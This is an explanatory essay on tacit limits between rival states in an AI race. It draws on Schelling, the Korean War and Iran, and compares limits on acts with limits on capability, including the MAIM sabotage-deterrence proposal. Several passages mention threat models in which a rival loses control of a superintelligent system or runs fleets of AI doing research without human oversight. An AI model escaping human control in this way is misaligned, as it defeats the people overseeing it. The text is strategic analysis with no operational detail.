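# Limits on acts and limits on capability in AI rivalry

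## What is a tacit limit between rivals?

A tacit limit is a restraint that rivals keep without a negotiated agreement, because each expects the other to keep it. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), when the United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but had strong reasons to keep any fight between them small. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, examines whether that Cold War experience can help the United States and China with new technologies, including artificial intelligence. One argument that follows fairly directly from Schelling's work is that limits between AI rivals are more likely to form around distinct acts, such as bombing a data center, than around how capable an AI system is. Few writers on AI put the argument in quite this form.

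The chief rivals are the United States and China. According to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, their race toward artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) will intensify along with their wider strategic competition. Private laboratories do most of the building, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and they compete with both domestic and foreign laboratories. A laboratory can do much less to a competitor than a state can. A state can sabotage, blockade or bomb a laboratory, which has no means of its own to retaliate.

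Since neither government wants to lose, it isn't obvious why either would hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a trust dilemma: each side would prefer mutual restraint, but will race if it expects the other to race. Racing is expensive, and it makes outcomes that both would hate more likely, such as a war over AI or a system that nobody controls. The two sides could agree to restraint by treaty, but successful arms treaties are rare. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, on whom *The Manhattan Trap* draws, blame much of this on inspection, because whatever lets a rival confirm compliance also shows it things worth hiding. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that states may be able to get around this problem for superintelligence projects, but expresses doubt about arms control for AI in general. Where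 inspection does block a treaty, any restraint will have to arise without one.

### Agreeing without talking

Schelling started with limited war. A war stays limited only if both sides recognize the same limits. These are hard to settle on because the sides' interests diverge, an offer to talk can look like weakness, and one side may prefer to leave the limits unsettled so that the other stays afraid of how far a war would go.

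The theory begins, though, with people who want the same thing. A couple lose each other in a department store, with no plan for where to meet. It does the husband no good to predict where his wife would go, since she is busy predicting where he would go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other is sure of it. Schelling called this a focal point: an outcome that parties converge on without talking, because it stands out to both of them. The quality of standing out in a way that each side expects the other to notice is salience. To see whether people can really do this, Schelling set puzzles to a small and, by his own account, unscientific sample. He told them to meet a stranger in New York City and gave them neither a place nor a time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. (The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut,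 which Schelling thought might explain the station.)

Another of the puzzles more closely resembles the situation of rivals. Two commanders each want as much of a territory as they can get, but neither wants a battle. Each has a copy of the same map and must order his troops to a line without contacting the other. The troops fight if the lines overlap, and also if the lines leave much empty ground between them. The map showed several roads but only one river. Fourteen players on each side drew their line exactly along the river. The fifteen who chose something else drew fourteen different lines, so almost none of them could have avoided a battle. A road would have worked just as well in principle, but nothing on the map distinguished one road from the others.

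The river may leave one commander with the better land, and the other accepts this because he cannot propose an alternative and knows what his opponent will expect of him. Small changes in presentation can move a focal point. When two players with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax bill without communicating, most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most players chose an even split. Whoever frames the question therefore has some influence over the answer before any bargaining starts.

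A limit also has to hold once the rivals have found it. Schelling explains this through examples of retreat. A negotiator who comes down from 60 percent to 50 can plausibly stop there, but one who comes down to 49 looks as if he will keep conceding. An army that has fallen back to a river can make a stand there, and its enemy will expect it to, but a mile further back it has no particular reason to stop. Similar reasoning discourages a side from crossing a limit in the first place. Once a limit is broken, nobody can be confident that the two sides will find another in time, so a breach puts every other restraint at risk.

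One of Schelling's examples was poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. Although there were earlier agreements on the subject, he judged the understanding to be largely tacit. The two sides could have followed other rules, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these might have been more impartial in their effect on the war. But if some gas were allowed, each side would have had to guess how much the other would accept, where and in what circumstances, and they would probably have guessed differently. Using no gas avoided this problem. Schelling concluded that the terms of a tacit agreement have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree.

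Schelling was careful not to claim that his theory could estimate how often rivals will find a limit. It only suggests where to look for the limit's terms. As evidence that limits are possible at all, he gave more weight to the absence of gas in the Second World War and the limits on the war in Korea than to all his puzzles.

### What each side left alone in Korea

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. A United Nations force under American command pushed the invaders back and advanced toward the Yalu, the river along the Chinese border. In October China sent in an army it called volunteers, and Soviet pilots secretly joined the air war. The two coalitions had not negotiated any rules about what each could attack.

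In the Korean War, American aircraft could have struck Chinese bases beyond the Yalu, but Washington forbade it because it feared that a wider war in Asia would lead to war with the Soviet Union in Europe (Bellamy, *Sanctuary in the Korean War*, 2012). This was a significant concession, because from late 1951 some 350 to 400 Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters flew from airfields on the Chinese side of the river (Zhang, *China, the Soviet Union, and the Korean War*, 2002). The United States also refrained from using atomic weapons.

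General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, complained that he had to fight with his hands tied, and one senator thought this unfair because China was fighting all out. The military chiefs disagreed in secret Senate testimony, which the historian H. W. Brands recounts in Smithsonian magazine's *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired*. Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief, said that sanctuary was "operating on both sides." Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Chinese aircraft had not attacked the front-line troops, the ports and supply lines in Korea, the bases in Japan, or the naval air forces.

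Chinese and Soviet records support this. Zhang finds that Beijing seems to have known that Washington had ruled out targets north of the Yalu, and that Beijing kept its own air operations defensive "in a reciprocal fashion," refusing to let its pilots attack the American rear area south of the 38th parallel. Stalin put his pilots in Chinese uniforms, painted their aircraft in North Korean colors, and forbade them to fly over the sea or near the front, or to speak Russian on the radio. American intelligence soon detected them anyway, but Washington kept quiet. The political scientist Austin Carson explains this silence as a way to stop public anger from widening the war, in a book reviewed in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020).

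These restraints needed no treaty partly because the boundaries were easy to recognize: a river, a coastline, and the difference between atomic and ordinary bombs. Neither side needed inspectors to learn that the other had bombed its airfields. Each side also had something to lose. The American chiefs thought their troops gained more from having their ports and crowded, exposed airfields left alone than they lost by not attacking China's bases. J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, recalled fearing that bombing north of the Yalu would bring in Soviet planes just as an American corps was evacuating by sea.

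China held back from some attacks that it couldn't have carried out anyway, because American bombing kept it from using any airfield inside North Korea and its short-ranged MiGs could not operate more than about 150 miles from home. On the American side, Vandenberg told the senators that Korea was already absorbing 80 to 85 percent of tactical air capacity. Restraint that coincides with weakness is poor evidence of a shared limit. Better evidence comes from moments when someone wanted to break the limit. In the summer of 1952, after American aircraft had struck dams and power stations in the North, the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked China to consider sending bombers by night against airfields and barracks in the South. Stalin, who feared escalation, warned Mao that an air force belonged to the state and so could not fight as "volunteers." The attacks did not take place, apart from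 some harassment by North Korean biplanes.

### Seeing the same line

Tacit limits depend on both sides seeing the same thing. Lebow argues in *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) that they often don't. He writes that signals and reference points make sense only in a context, which comes from the actors' history, culture and earlier dealings with each other. On this view, Schelling mistook the outlook of American Cold War strategists for logic that anyone would share. Dan Reiter writes in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable that calling soldiers "volunteers" signaled limited intentions in Korea, but that it remains unexplained why this convention should carry that meaning for an enemy.

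Schelling had already conceded much of this. Prominence, he wrote, depends on the time, the place and who the people are; only a mathematician would "naturally" go to the center of gravity of an irregular area. But his more ambitious proposals assumed much more. In a 1961 memo on the Berlin crisis, he suggested using a few nuclear weapons to convey resolve to Moscow. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the Pentagon official Paul Nitze objected that the Soviets might answer three weapons with six, and the Americans six with twelve, until one side decided to strike first in earnest. Nitze's objection fits Schelling's theory of limits fairly well, since three, six and twelve differ only in degree.

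The Korean War offers evidence for both sides of the dispute. In the autumn of 1950, China warned against an American advance toward its border, and most officials in Washington wrongly doubted that it would intervene in full. Yet within months the same two governments were observing roughly matching limits in the air, despite having very little trust or common culture. Rivals probably need less shared background to recognize a river as a limit than to understand a verbal warning. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI, because few boundaries in that field are as visible as the Yalu River, and the United States and China have had little time to learn how the other interprets them.

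Rivals can sometimes supply the missing background on purpose. One of Schelling's parachutists remarks, before anyone expects to jump, that if he ever had to find someone on the ground he would head for the highest hill. The other thinks this is a stupid idea because climbing hurts his legs. When the plane fails, the second man climbs the hill anyway, because it is the only proposal either of them has heard. One side's statement can establish a limit even if the other side never accepted it, provided that the other side heard it and no competing proposal has made it unclear.

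### Red lines and agreements

China's 1950 warning was a red line, a declared or implied boundary whose crossing is meant to bring a response. A red line restrains only the party it addresses, through fear of that response. The AI proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the same kind of threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects. A mutual limit instead restrains both parties, and each keeps to it because it expects the other to do the same.

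In practice, red lines and mutual limits overlap. Collins's worry about Soviet planes shows that an unstated threat helped maintain the mutual limits in Korea. The difference still matters after a breach. If a state crosses a red line, its rival must decide whether to carry out the threat. The rival can punish the breach of a mutual limit simply by no longer holding back.

An explicit limit is one that the parties have stated to each other and accepted. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch, as Shanahan notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Stating a limit removes some of the uncertainty about where it lies, but doesn't provide anyone to enforce it. States mostly rely on reciprocity to uphold arms control agreements, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI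 Development* (2020). It cites early twentieth-century rules on submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas, where governments wanted restraint but could not sustain it in wartime. Schelling likewise saw a gradation between tacit and explicit bargaining, with both depending partly on expectations.

### What a limit can attach to

In AI, a limit can apply to an act against a rival, such as destroying a data center or stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Giving AI a role in nuclear launch decisions also belongs in this category because it directly affects whether the rival survives a crisis, though it doesn't fit as neatly because it isn't an attack.

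A limit can instead apply to a development activity, something a state or company does while building AI. Many strategists worry, for example, about letting AI systems run AI research without people, because the systems would then be building their own successors. Such work may take place entirely inside one company and do no immediate harm to anyone outside it.

Finally, a limit can apply to a capability level. The rivals would restrain themselves, or one would respond, once an AI system reached a certain ability or a certain value on some stand-in for it. A ceiling on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, would be one such limit.

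The same fear can lead to any of the three limits. Two governments afraid of AI-run attacks on their power grids could leave each other's grids alone, stop training AI systems to break into industrial controls, or hold every system below some score on a test of hacking skill. The rule about grids has the "no gas" form, but a limit on test scores needs a number, and the rivals would have to arrive at the same one.

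## Why might an act make a clearer line than a capability level?

At least in simple cases, an attack on a power grid either happens or it doesn't, whereas capability increases by degrees. A laboratory whose model can exploit one software flaw in ten may next train a model that exploits one in eight, and neither figure is a natural place to stop.

Both sides also tend to know when an act has taken place. The operator of a bombed data center would find out at once, and the attacker would know that the operator knew. Capability is harder to see, sometimes even for the people who built the system. A laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A finished model can also become more capable without further training if engineers give it better tools, let it spend longer on each problem, or divide the work among many copies. Even a rival with complete records of the training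 run would therefore have to guess what the system could do a year later.

AI systems' abilities are also uneven. A system may outdo specialists at one task and fail at another that looks easier, so two governments could measure everything perfectly and still disagree about which measurement counts. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Smokey this is not Nam or already over the red line*, attributes the difficulty of drawing clear red lines to this unevenness and to progress that comes from many small improvements. It adds that a system can score very well on a benchmark long before it is dangerous enough for the result to serve as a line.

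The victim of an act can answer it in kind. A state that loses a data center can destroy one, and a state whose model weights are stolen can try to steal some in return, so each side can estimate beforehand what retaliation a breach would bring. A state has no equivalent reply to a rival's high test score. It could try to raise its own score, but it was presumably doing that already, and its other options, such as sabotage or a missile strike, are far more severe than the offense. Schelling warned that a threat of all-out retaliation gives an enemy who has decided to transgress every reason to start with an all-out strike. Similarly, a laboratory that expects the same punishment whether it exceeds a capability limit by a little or a lot might as well exceed it by a lot.

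An act is also hard to approach gradually. A government can move bombers closer to a border, but dropping the first bomb is still very different from moving the last bomber. Laboratories have little choice but to approach a capability level gradually, and each improvement is too small to justify a crisis.

### Two estimates of one system

Measurement error causes more trouble the closer a system is to the line. Suppose two states each estimate the capability of a rival's AI system to judge whether it has passed a line, T. Their errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s, which is roughly the size of a typical error. If p is the chance that one state's estimate is above T, the chance that the two states disagree is 2p(1 − p), since either state could be the one with the estimate above T.

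| What is actually the case | Chance that one state sees a crossing | Chance that the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Capability is exactly T | 50% | 50% |
| Capability is T + s | 84% | 27% |
| Capability is T + 2s | 98% | 4% |
| A clear yes-or-no act has occurred | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The last row models an act as having either happened or not, with the traces of these two outcomes 6s apart. Each government sets its cutoff halfway between them, so it misjudges whether the act happened only if its error exceeds 3s.

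If the rival's capability rises in steps of s/4, it takes sixteen steps to go from T − 2s to T + 2s. If the two states make fresh estimates after each step, they will probably disagree about whether the rival has crossed the line after about four of them. Even the step that begins exactly at T raises each state's chance of judging that the rival has crossed the line only from 50 to 60 percent. There is no step that both states can confidently call the breach, and by the time they mostly agree that one has occurred, the rival is well past the line.

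### When each side waits for the other

*Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to doubt that a capability line would work even for flagrant cases, where the chance of disagreement may be only 4 percent. In its model, two witnesses to an offense each want to punish the offender only if the other will too. In the main example, France and the United States would each sanction any government that kills more than 1 percent of its civilians, and each relies on its own estimate. Suppose the American estimate is exactly 1 percent. The French estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, so the United States puts the chance of French sanctions at 50 percent. With one set of payoffs in the paper, a witness must be 67 percent confident that the other will join in before sanctions are worthwhile. The United States therefore imposes no sanctions in this case or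 in cases slightly above 1 percent. France can work this out, so it raises its own threshold, which gives the United States a reason to raise its threshold again. In the paper's simulations, the average threshold drifted until everyone sanctioned everything or nobody sanctioned anything.

A rule against using chemical weapons does better. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a government has used them, and each witness's test for residue is wrong 5 percent of the time. A witness who finds residue can be 79 percent sure that the other witness has found it too, which is above the 67 percent threshold. A witness who finds none can be fairly sure that the other will do nothing. Neither result leaves a witness undecided, so the unraveling never starts.

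The model fits two AI rivals only loosely. It describes punishers who each want to act only if the others do, which fits allies deciding whether to respond together. It may also describe two rivals deciding whether their mutual restraint is over, if neither wants to be the only one to abandon it. But a state willing to enforce a line by itself has no need to coordinate, and Hoffman and colleagues accept that thresholds can work in that case. An environmental agency, for example, sues companies whose pollution exceeds a set level without asking what anyone else has measured. A government could likewise decide privately to sabotage a rival's project once its own estimate passed T. However, the rival would not know that estimate and might cross the line without realizing it.

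Thresholds can also work when everyone reads the same instrument. The paper suggests that Harvard students could keep to a rule about wearing flip-flops at 95 degrees because a large digital thermometer overlooks Harvard Square. A test of AI capability that both governments trusted would serve the same purpose, but they would probably have to negotiate it. A coarse scale also helps somewhat. With ten possible levels and errors of one level, a threshold can work if the confidence each witness requires is between 33 and 67 percent. With twenty levels and errors of two, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 percent.

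A simpler explanation for the popularity of yes-or-no rules is that people find them easier to notice and explain. Hoffman and colleagues grant that this plays some part, but doubt that it explains cases where leaders had a great deal at stake and thought hard about the decision. For example, Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more effective or humane than conventional weapons on Iwo Jima, but the United States did not use it.

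Iwo Jima also shows a drawback of such rules, which is that a ban on a type of weapon only roughly matches the harm that people care about. Barack Obama considered war over Bashar al-Assad's chemical weapons after doing little about the killing of roughly 100,000 Syrian civilians by other means, and many commentators thought this absurd. Hoffman and colleagues defend him by arguing that the rule about chemical weapons was the one that could be sustained. In AI the mismatch could be much larger, because two governments could refrain from every attack on each other's laboratories while both built systems that neither could control.

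### Acts by degrees

The argument so far has used bombing as its example, which is an easy case. Most hostile acts against an AI project would be less distinct. An intruder in a laboratory's network might read email, copy the weights, slow a training run by corrupting some of its data, erase the servers, or wreck the cooling system so that the chips burn out. A rule of "no attacks on data centers" would leave it unclear whether cutting the power supply counts, or whether planting malicious code that has not yet done anything does. Rivals who tolerated some disruption would soon have to settle how much to allow, as would commanders who tolerated some use of gas.

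Some of these acts differ in kind. Copying data leaves the owner's copy intact, while erasing it destroys that copy. Engineers can restore an erased server from a backup, but they have to replace a melted chip with a new one. Firing a missile is unmistakably different from any of these acts, as is a strike that kills people. The reasoning therefore supports a limit that follows one of these differences in kind. A rule that allowed sabotage up to some amount of damage would also be a limit on acts, but it would have nearly all the faults of a capability threshold.

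Secrecy is the more serious difficulty. The 0.3 percent in the illustration depends on the assumption that an act leaves traces 6s away from those of no act. But a training run that fails because of sabotage may look very much like one that fails because of a software bug. If the traces are only 2s apart, the chance of disagreement rises to 27 percent, the same as for a capability one standard deviation past the line. Secrecy also weakens the case for acts in the model of the two witnesses. If the error rate of the chemical test rises from 5 to 20 percent, a witness who finds residue can be only 50 percent sure that the other has found it, so the rule is no better than the one about casualties. Even a victim who is certain of the sabotage may not be certain who did it. Acts make clearer lines when they are hard to hide, which is true of missile strikes but often not of theft and sabotage.

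### Getting around the line

A rival that wants something a line forbids will look for the line's weak points. The political scientist Dan Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger who tries to make gains by fait accompli and a defender who sets red lines to prevent it. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains the term with the example of an armed criminal and a wealthy man holding a wallet. The criminal could shoot the man or demand the wallet at gunpoint. He commits a fait accompli if he grabs the wallet and bets that the man won't attack him to get it back. Russia took Crimea this way in 2014.

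In Altman's theory, four weaknesses make red lines vulnerable. An arbitrary line has nothing to distinguish it from another line slightly further on, and an imprecise one leaves people unsure what counts as crossing it. An incomplete line leaves the challenger another route to much the same gain. If a line is unverifiable, the defender cannot establish that anyone crossed it. Such gray areas seem to attract challengers, since two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted an ambiguous stretch of border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries.

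Altman's cases are about territory and Cold War crises. When applied to AI, the four weaknesses count against both limits on acts and limits on capability, though not equally.

| Weakness | "No attacks on data centers" | "No system above level T" |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Slight if the rule is none at all, serious if it permits some damage | Serious, since a system just above T is much like one just below |
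| Imprecise | Moderate: does cutting the power count? | Serious: ability at which tasks, and with which tools? |
| Incomplete | Serious: theft, blockade and chip embargoes remain | Moderate: a state can run many systems just below T |
| Unverifiable | Slight for missiles, serious for hidden sabotage | Serious without access to the laboratory |

The long dispute over Iran's nuclear program offers some evidence on the right-hand column, because outside powers kept trying to draw lines through a capability that was growing by degrees. According to The American Interest's *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (2012), the United States, Israel and others had shifted their lines so often that they were damaging their own credibility. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) pointed out that by singling out uranium enrichment above 90 percent, Washington gave the impression that it would tolerate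 work on warhead design. Herzog (2012), in *Beyond the Red Line*, noted that an opponent may take any declared threshold as permission to go right up to it, and keeps the initiative in deciding when to go further. Five years later, Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) still found no clear, internationally accepted definition of the activities that make up a nuclear weapons program. Levite and Dalton (July 2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, were still urging policymakers to understand the nuclear threshold better.

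Lines on acts usually fail in a different way, because the rival gets what it wants without crossing them. Altman calls this advancing without attacking, and one of the two crises he studies in detail is the Berlin blockade. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to West Berlin without opening fire. The Western powers then supplied the city by air, which left Moscow to decide whether to shoot down their planes, and it chose not to. After China occupied several areas along its disputed border with India in 2020, Altman suggested that India might advance elsewhere along the border without firing first. Seven weeks later, according to War on the Rocks, Indian troops occupied heights near one of the Chinese positions and avoided places where they would have had to dislodge Chinese soldiers.

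In these episodes, governments went to considerable trouble to avoid firing first, which suggests that the line against firing did constrain them. But it limited their methods much more than it limited the outcome. A limit on attacking data centers might similarly prevent missile strikes while leaving each side free to cut off the other's supply of chips, hire away its engineers, or get so far ahead that the protected data centers no longer mattered.

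Even an obvious breach may go unanswered. Hoffman and colleagues think states risk war over worthless islands because a rule against taking any territory is sustainable, whereas a rule protecting only valuable territory is not, citing the Falklands War as an example. But Altman counts 36 island seizures since 1918, and only the Falklands seizure led to war. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. A landing on an island is about as distinct as an act can be, so distinctness evidently isn't enough. The victim must also care enough to fight, and the challenger must believe that it does. For this reason Altman thinks clear declarations are "no panacea" and often prefers tripwires, which are troops stationed where an aggressor would have to attack them.

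One article in War on the Rocks praises Altman's research on territory but finds little evidence that adversaries plan faits accomplis against the United States. That may be right about land, but AI capability raises a different worry, because a laboratory can make a gain inside its own buildings without taking anything from anyone. Unlike a seized island, that gain can't be taken back, because the researchers will still know how they trained the system. Each of the sixteen small steps in the illustration is a limited gain of this kind, and at each one the rival must either accept it or start a crisis over very little.

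### Limits learned through practice

Rivals that find it hard to judge which acts will bring a response might learn by trying. States hack one another constantly and have mostly kept this from becoming war. Michael Fischerkeller (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, calls the result an "agreed competition." The phrase adapts Herman Kahn's "agreed battle," in which two sides accept limitations and gradually learn which moves are within the rules and which are escalation. Kahn thought this could happen without a deliberate bargain, and even if the two sides understood the limits somewhat differently.

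Fischerkeller, who wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses under a Pentagon contract, distinguishes the feature that draws both sides' attention, such as the type of target, from the range of behavior toward it that they come to accept. Schelling often treated the two as one. In cyberspace the overriding limit appears to be that operations must stay below the level of armed conflict, and Fischerkeller expects more specific limits to develop beneath it as states act, respond and watch each other's responses. He contrasts this with the usual American approach, in which like-minded governments agree on a norm and then try to persuade everyone else. He does not see distrust as an obstacle, and Schelling had thought that adversaries might need to acknowledge their distrust openly before they could reach any real understanding.

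If the theory is right, it adds to the case for limits on acts, because practice requires repetition. A state can break into foreign networks many times, in slightly different ways, and learn from each reaction, but an AI system passes a given level of capability only once. By the time the other side has reacted, if it noticed at all, the two are dealing with the next level, and what they learned about the last one may not apply.

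It is less clear that the theory is right. Hacking may have stayed below the level of war because states find espionage more useful than destruction, or because they fear an ordinary military response, and neither explanation requires an unspoken agreement. The main limit is also partly a matter of degree, since someone must judge how much disruption is equivalent to an armed attack. Fischerkeller considered the competition immature. He worried that some states would try to make seriously disruptive operations acceptable, and that others would escalate by accident because they had misread what was allowed. He also thought its stability depended on the balance of power, since a state in lasting decline might see no way to recover except by breaking the unspoken agreement. That matters a good deal if one side pulls far ahead in AI.

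His possible example of a move outside the competition is the use of code against Iran's uranium centrifuges. The operation destroyed equipment, which should have crossed one of the clearest lines available, but no war followed. The rules may have been less settled than they looked. Or Iran and every other government watching may have learned how much damage an enemy could do to Iran without starting a war. Learning by practice can move a limit outward as easily as fix it in place, and the parties may not find out which has happened until someone tries a larger attack.

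## Can a capability threshold serve as a trigger for sabotage?

Other states besides Iran have had their weapons programs sabotaged. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic bomb work and American cyber operations against North Korea's nuclear program. MAIM would extend the practice to AI, and rivals would know of the threat in advance.

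The proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from two fears about a rival that builds superintelligence. The rival may lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. A government that expects one or the other has little reason to wait and see which. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes how domination might come about. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja add that American promises to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia.

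The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and a lead that small would not ordinarily let either one dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion, or "fully autonomous AI research and development," could make the lead too large to close. People would also oversee very little of the work, so the risk of losing control would rise.

Rivals would start with espionage. They could then escalate to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The milder steps give the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects easy targets for now because data centers are too big and give off too much heat to move underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply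 of advanced chips for months or years.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM would come before the rival finished its project, so someone has to decide when a project has gone too far.

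The writings that set out MAIM describe the trigger for sabotage in quite different ways. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed in TIME, urged Washington to make clear that it would retaliate against any "destabilizing AI project," especially one aiming for superintelligence. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names critical capabilities, including expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack. Hendrycks has also offered the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. The first trigger would require a rival to guess what a project is for, and the second to measure how much virology, for example, a system knows. The third depends only on whether a laboratory is running such a fleet.

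### Seven conditions for deterrence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI because it thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. It agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will act against a rival that is building a superintelligence, but doubts that threats of sabotage would produce a stable result. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and illustrates its framework with the example of Taiwan. The United States is vague about exactly how it would respond, but its red line is the start of a large-scale Chinese attack. China could not invade without crossing that line, and everyone would notice if it did.

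The conditions are much harder to meet if the line is instead a level of AI capability. The right-hand column shows how MIRI's objections apply to such a line.

| Condition | A line at a level of AI capability |
|---|---|
| The unwanted action requires crossing the line | Doubtful, since a system may become dangerous through a skill that nobody measured |
| The deterrer can monitor the line | Fails without access to the laboratory |
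| The deterrer can communicate the line clearly | Fails unless both sides accept the same test |
| The deterrer is able to carry out the threat | Doubtful for any line, since sabotage may only delay a project |
| The deterrer is willing to carry it out | Weak, since no single improvement seems worth a crisis |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Doubtful for any line, since the prize may be world dominance |
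| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain for any line |

MIRI regards the lack of a clear line that outsiders can monitor as MAIM's main weakness. One difficulty is where to draw the line. If governments wait until AI systems can do research unaided, they leave themselves almost no time to act, because the step from permitted uses such as writing software to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal might be very short. If they set the line earlier, ordinary products will cross it, because a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended it. An early line based on research ability would therefore come close to forbidding AI progress in general, but Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to leave room for ordinary AI.

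Developers also can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding flaws in software. A laboratory may therefore cross a capability threshold by accident and find out only afterwards. Deterrence works by influencing choices, so a threat could prevent this only by stopping the laboratory from training the model at all.

A government that intends to cross a capability threshold can do so in small steps, a tactic that MIRI calls salami slicing and compares to deterrence problems in Ukraine and Taiwan. In AI, the steps can be small without anyone planning it, because each new model speeds up researchers' work a little more than the last one did.

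Inspections would help with much of this. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give each state the leverage to demand inspections of its rival's projects. MIRI objects that this is circular. To threaten sabotage when a rival crosses a line, a state must be able to see the crossing. It needs inspections to see it, and it can get inspections only through a threat that already works. A state could instead threaten things that aren't hidden, such as harmless data centers or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival opens its laboratories. MIRI thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would have good reason to resist it as blackmail.

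It also argues that sabotage probably would not stop a determined project. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version when something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, players often had the United States and China sabotage each other's projects, and both sides kept building, but more slowly. If sabotage only delays a project, a state would need to threaten wider punishment, with a higher risk of war, even if the threshold were better defined.

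### Attacking on a guess

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), analysts at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, expected that if two rival governments didn't know at what point AI would become dangerous, each would scrutinize the other's AI work with almost paranoid intensity. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack." He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and prefers a strategy of mutual restraint and resilience.

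Repeated reviews can make a false alarm likely even if each review is rarely wrong. Suppose each government reviews the other's leading project once a month, and each review has a 2 percent chance of wrongly finding that the project has crossed the threshold. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on either side within three years is 1 − 0.98⁷², or about 77 percent. A government would probably check again before attacking, which would lower the risk. But the more it fears a sudden breakthrough, the less time it will think it has for a second check.

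In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold examines what governments can observe. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design. Chips and data centers are relatively easy to count, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of two American administrations with a model it had built cheaply, partly through better algorithms.

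Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and that they would have to watch at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone. This surveillance could cause a crisis, because spying to measure a rival's progress is hard to tell apart from spying to steal its work. A state that fears sabotage also has a strong reason to make its AI look less capable than it is.

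Nuclear deterrence avoids much of this trouble. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear powers tolerate one another's warheads and retaliate only against a launch. They find no equivalent in AI development to an unmistakable nuclear strike. They also observe that governments currently see training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and a missile strike on a data center as unacceptable. Physical sabotage under MAIM would therefore break a limit on acts to enforce a limit on capability. The saboteur would be the one visibly breaking a limit, and would have to fear the response. Even a cyberattack might be risky, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one.

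MAIM is still possible. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. It gives a 60 percent chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The paper lists the lack of clear red lines as one reason to doubt that China would attack.

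### The authors' reply

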